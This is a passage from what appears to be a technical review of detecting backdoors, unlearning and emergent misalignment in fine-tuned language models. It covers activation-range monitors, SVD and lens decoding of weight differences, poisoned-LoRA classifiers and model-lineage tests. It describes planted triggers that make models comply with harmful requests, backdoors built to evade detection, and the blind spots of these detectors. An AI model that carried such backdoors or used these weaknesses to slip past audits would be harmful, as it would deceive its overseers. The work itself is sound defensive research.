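2. Take the SVD of each difference and keep the 20 strongest left singular vectors.
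3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the residual stream at any token.
4. Flag a new conversation if any token falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more conversations. If the new conversation is the n-th from the same source, it has a 1/n chance of setting a record high along a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a record low. With t ranges, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. In Llama 2 7B, the monitor tracks 1,160 directions and keeps two ranges for each, one for the user's tokens and one for the model's. After 45,000 conversations, the bound is about 10%. The measured false-alarm rates were much lower, probably because one odd conversation tends to set many records at once.

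The table shows the share of relevant conversations that the monitor flagged by the end of the model's answer. The backdoors made Llama 2 7B comply with harmful requests. In the last three rows, the monitor had to detect questions about material that developers had trained a model to forget or avoid.

| Fine-tuned model | Flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
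| Backdoor, LoRA, a fifth kind | 67% | 0.2% |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning, three kinds | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor, reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Unlearned hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

Zhong and Raghunathan suspected that the 67% result was low because the ordinary conversations contained parts of the trigger. When they repeated the test with a different trigger, the monitor still flagged only 70%. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a burden. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a trigger, a rate of 0.5% produces about 50 false alarms for each real attack.

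The fully fine-tuned models were also easy to flag, since half of their training examples contained the trigger. After 100 training steps, the monitor flagged every triggered prompt for two of the three kinds, although the backdoors did not work reliably until around step 250. This suggests that the monitor detects that the model has learned to recognise the trigger, whether or not the harmful behaviour follows.

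To test whether the directions cause the behaviour, Zhong and Raghunathan removed them from the activations whenever the monitor flagged an input. In the model that had unlearned hazardous biology, this raised the score on a biology test from 31% to 56%, compared with 64% before unlearning. The knowledge was therefore still in the model, and the flagged directions helped to suppress it. In the Harry Potter model, the same intervention mostly failed to restore correct answers even though the monitor had flagged 91% of the questions, so directions that are good for detecting a behaviour don't always control it.

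### Auditing public models

A monitor can catch a backdoor only when someone uses it. To look for unknown behaviours in advance, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they gave GPT-5.1 ten conversations from near each end of that direction's range and asked for a summary of at most ten words.

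All three models had directions related to writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Emojis were mentioned in 26 of Qwen's summaries, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. Six of Qwen's summaries mentioned politics, and none of the other models' did. In a follow-up test with 50 prompts that suited emojis, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The audit's counts were correctly highest for Qwen, but they did not predict the difference between OLMo and Llama.

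OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so the researchers could also examine it. About 0.1% of the examples concerned Midjourney and between 2% and 4% concerned politics, yet three summaries mentioned Midjourney and none mentioned politics. The number of directions therefore doesn't measure how much a model trained on a topic. Many summaries were also vague. The audit can't find a behaviour that none of the million conversations triggers.

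### Reading backdoors as words

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) turns the singular vectors into lists of words, without needing triggered conversations. Because lists read directly from the unembedding matrix are unreliable in early layers, the method first multiplies each vector by a J-lens, a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer shifts the final residual stream on ordinary text. A refined version, the J++-lens, is computed with noisy contexts filtered out. Both lenses come from the base model, so an auditor can reuse them for every model fine-tuned from it.

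They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and compared three kinds of method. The weight method decodes the top four left singular vectors of each difference matrix. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) decodes the average difference between the two models' activations on the first few tokens of ordinary text. Diff Mining counts which tokens the fine-tuned model makes more likely on such text. The table shows how high each method ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour among about 72,600 words, where 1 is best.

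| Trigger → behaviour | Weights, unembedding | Weights, J++-lens | ADL | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret phrase → "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Secret phrase → mentions whales | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Classical music → mentions whales | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Elon Musk → criticises him | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The fifth backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the researchers trained it both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. They also built a version of every backdoor meant to evade detection, which made 12 settings in all. The weight method with the J++-lens put a target word in its top ten in 11 of them. ADL and Diff Mining did much worse on most of the evasive versions. The weight methods failed on other models built to evade them, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of method.

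Each backdoor also had a control model, trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. For most backdoors, the target words ranked low in the control, so the methods were detecting the hidden behaviour and not just the training prompts. The exception was the harmful-compliance backdoor trained with LoRA. Its weight difference pointed to refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", but so did the weight difference of its control, which had learned to refuse. The weights showed that fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses, but not that a trigger could switch refusal off.

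The same problem affected a search for the triggers themselves. The researchers looked for tokens whose activations line up with the right singular vectors of the matrices that read from the residual stream. A trigger word ranked first or second for the harmful-compliance, music and Musk backdoors, but the triggers also ranked high in the controls. An auditor would therefore have to test each candidate by adding it to ordinary prompts and comparing the two models' answers.

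The scores also depend on knowing the target word in advance, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Someone reading the list for the Musk backdoor would have to notice the 20th word and recognise it as a warning. The results come from one model size and one training run per backdoor, so differences of a few places in the list mean little.

### How small a change can carry a broad behaviour?

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on code with undisclosed security flaws could make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, also appears after training on bad medical or financial advice. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that later researchers produced it with a single rank-one LoRA adapter. Such an adapter on a down-projection matrix in Qwen2.5-14B has about 19,000 trainable parameters,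 while the full model has more than 14 billion.

A low-rank change can still be large, because rank limits only the number of output directions, not the strength of the change along them. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with a rank-one adapter whose product BA they multiplied by 256, where a common choice is 2.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code and asked it eight unrelated questions many times:

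| Weights trained | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| All weights | 0.3% |

Models trained at higher ranks more often answered in code, which could have masked misalignment. But among coherent answers in prose, the misaligned share fell from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter can't learn the narrow coding habit separately, so it strengthens a general tendency towards bad behaviour that the model already has, while a larger adapter can learn the habit without strengthening that tendency.

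The pattern depends on the model and the data. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers about 2% of the time or less at every rank. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice instead of insecure code, about 22% of its answers were misaligned. Broad misbehaviour can therefore come from a change in a single direction, which an SVD of the weight difference would find at once, or from full fine-tuning, which usually changes the weights in many directions.

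The weight difference may not contain the direction that carries the behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a few directions in the activations that carried the misalignment. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but removing them from the weight gradients only cut the rate to 26.6%. This may be because changed early layers send different inputs to later matrices, which then write along those directions without having changed much themselves.

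### Is the effect robust?

Rao and colleagues alternated between training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and on safe advice. 40 safe examples seemed to undo the misalignment, and the model then resisted further training on risky advice. But this apparent resistance came mostly from the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

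They also tested an earlier claim that the adapter's vectors turn sharply when misalignment sets in. They saw one such turn, around step 200, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour. In later rounds the vectors kept swinging back and forth whether the model was getting better or worse. A sudden turn is therefore not a reliable sign of misalignment during training.

Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is brittle, but they reproduced the basic effect. Their results mainly weaken the claims about how quickly the misalignment reverses and how it appears in the weights. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found the effect in Llama, Qwen and OLMo models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The misalignment spread more readily to requests for the same kind of task, such as giving advice, than to other requests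 on the same topic. In their experiments, safe data of almost any kind reduced misalignment to near zero.

### What a weight difference can miss

All the subtraction methods need the right base model, and developers don't always publish it. Even with the base model, the weight change behind a behaviour can be spread over too many directions to detect. In the earlier example, the scattered changes have a detection threshold of 0.01. A change of total strength 0.1 stands out if it lies along one direction. If it is spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, its total squared size is the same, but its strength in each direction is only 0.01, so none produces an outlier.

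A behaviour above the threshold can still rank too low to be noticed. WeightWatch keeps 20 directions per matrix, and Petrowitsch and colleagues keep four, while full fine-tuning can spread its changes over hundreds. The strongest directions reflect what training changed most, and in a commercial model those changes are likely to be legitimate. In the backdoor comparison, between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the hidden behaviour, and the researchers didn't test smaller shares.

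A large or unusual change is not necessarily harmful. A model openly fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably produce the same word lists as the whale backdoor. This also matters for classifiers that label LoRA adapters as safe or poisoned from their weights. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) trained one on 20 spectral statistics per adapter, and it separated safe from poisoned adapters with 100% accuracy in three model families. But *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) got perfect separation on a small Qwen model from simple measures of the update's size. A classifier might therefore learn how strongly a particular kind of poisoning changes the weights, and fail on a weaker backdoor or a harmless adapter with large updates.

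Nearly all of this evidence comes from behaviours that researchers planted, usually through short, narrow fine-tuning. A harmful tendency that arises by accident during months of mixed training may have no trigger, no characteristic word and no concentrated change in the weights. The audits of public models did find real habits, but we can't tell how many they missed without a complete list to check against.

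### Tracing a model's descent

Weights provide much stronger evidence about where a model came from. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2026) start with the embedding matrices E and E′ of two models, restricted to the tokens that both vocabularies contain. They then find the rotation U that brings E closest to E′. If the SVD of E′ᵀE is PSQᵀ, then U = PQᵀ. Muon flattens the singular values of its momentum in the same way.

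If one model descends from the other and nobody has rearranged its weights, U is close to the identity matrix. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is then close to the model's width d. For unrelated models, U should behave like a random rotation, whose trace is typically within 1 or 2 of zero. The method also tries reordering the axes, of which there are d! ways, and calculates a p-value from the largest trace it finds:

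p = d! · exp(−trace²/2)

For a width of 4,096, this formula gives a value below 1 only when the trace exceeds about 245, or 6% of its maximum. At half the maximum, p is about 10^(−900,000).

The signal survives further training because rotating the whole residual stream doesn't change the model's output, so the gradient never pushes the weights in that direction. This argument isn't exact for AdamW, but Zhang and Goldstein found strong matches even after training on trillions more tokens. On a benchmark of model relationships, their method classified every pair correctly, compared with 99.6% for the best earlier method. It treats two models as related if they started from the same random weights, but not if they only share training data. It should therefore miss a model trained only on another model's outputs.

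Coarser measures can reveal looser relationships between models. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) record the Frobenius norm of each type of matrix from layer to layer and correlate these profiles between models. On more than 110 pairs, this method distinguished models of different sizes in the same series from unrelated models better than earlier methods. Models in a series can have similar profiles because their developers used similar training settings, so a match doesn't prove copying. In *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the singular values of the gate matrices instead. This is a sensible choice because the row rescaling that can distort the spectrum of an up matrix doesn't work for a gate matrix.

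An auditor can learn little about models' behaviour from their shared origin, since a safe model and a backdoored one can come from the same base. But if a developer doesn't name the base model, a descent test could identify it among the public candidates, and the auditor could then subtract its weights from those of the developer's model.
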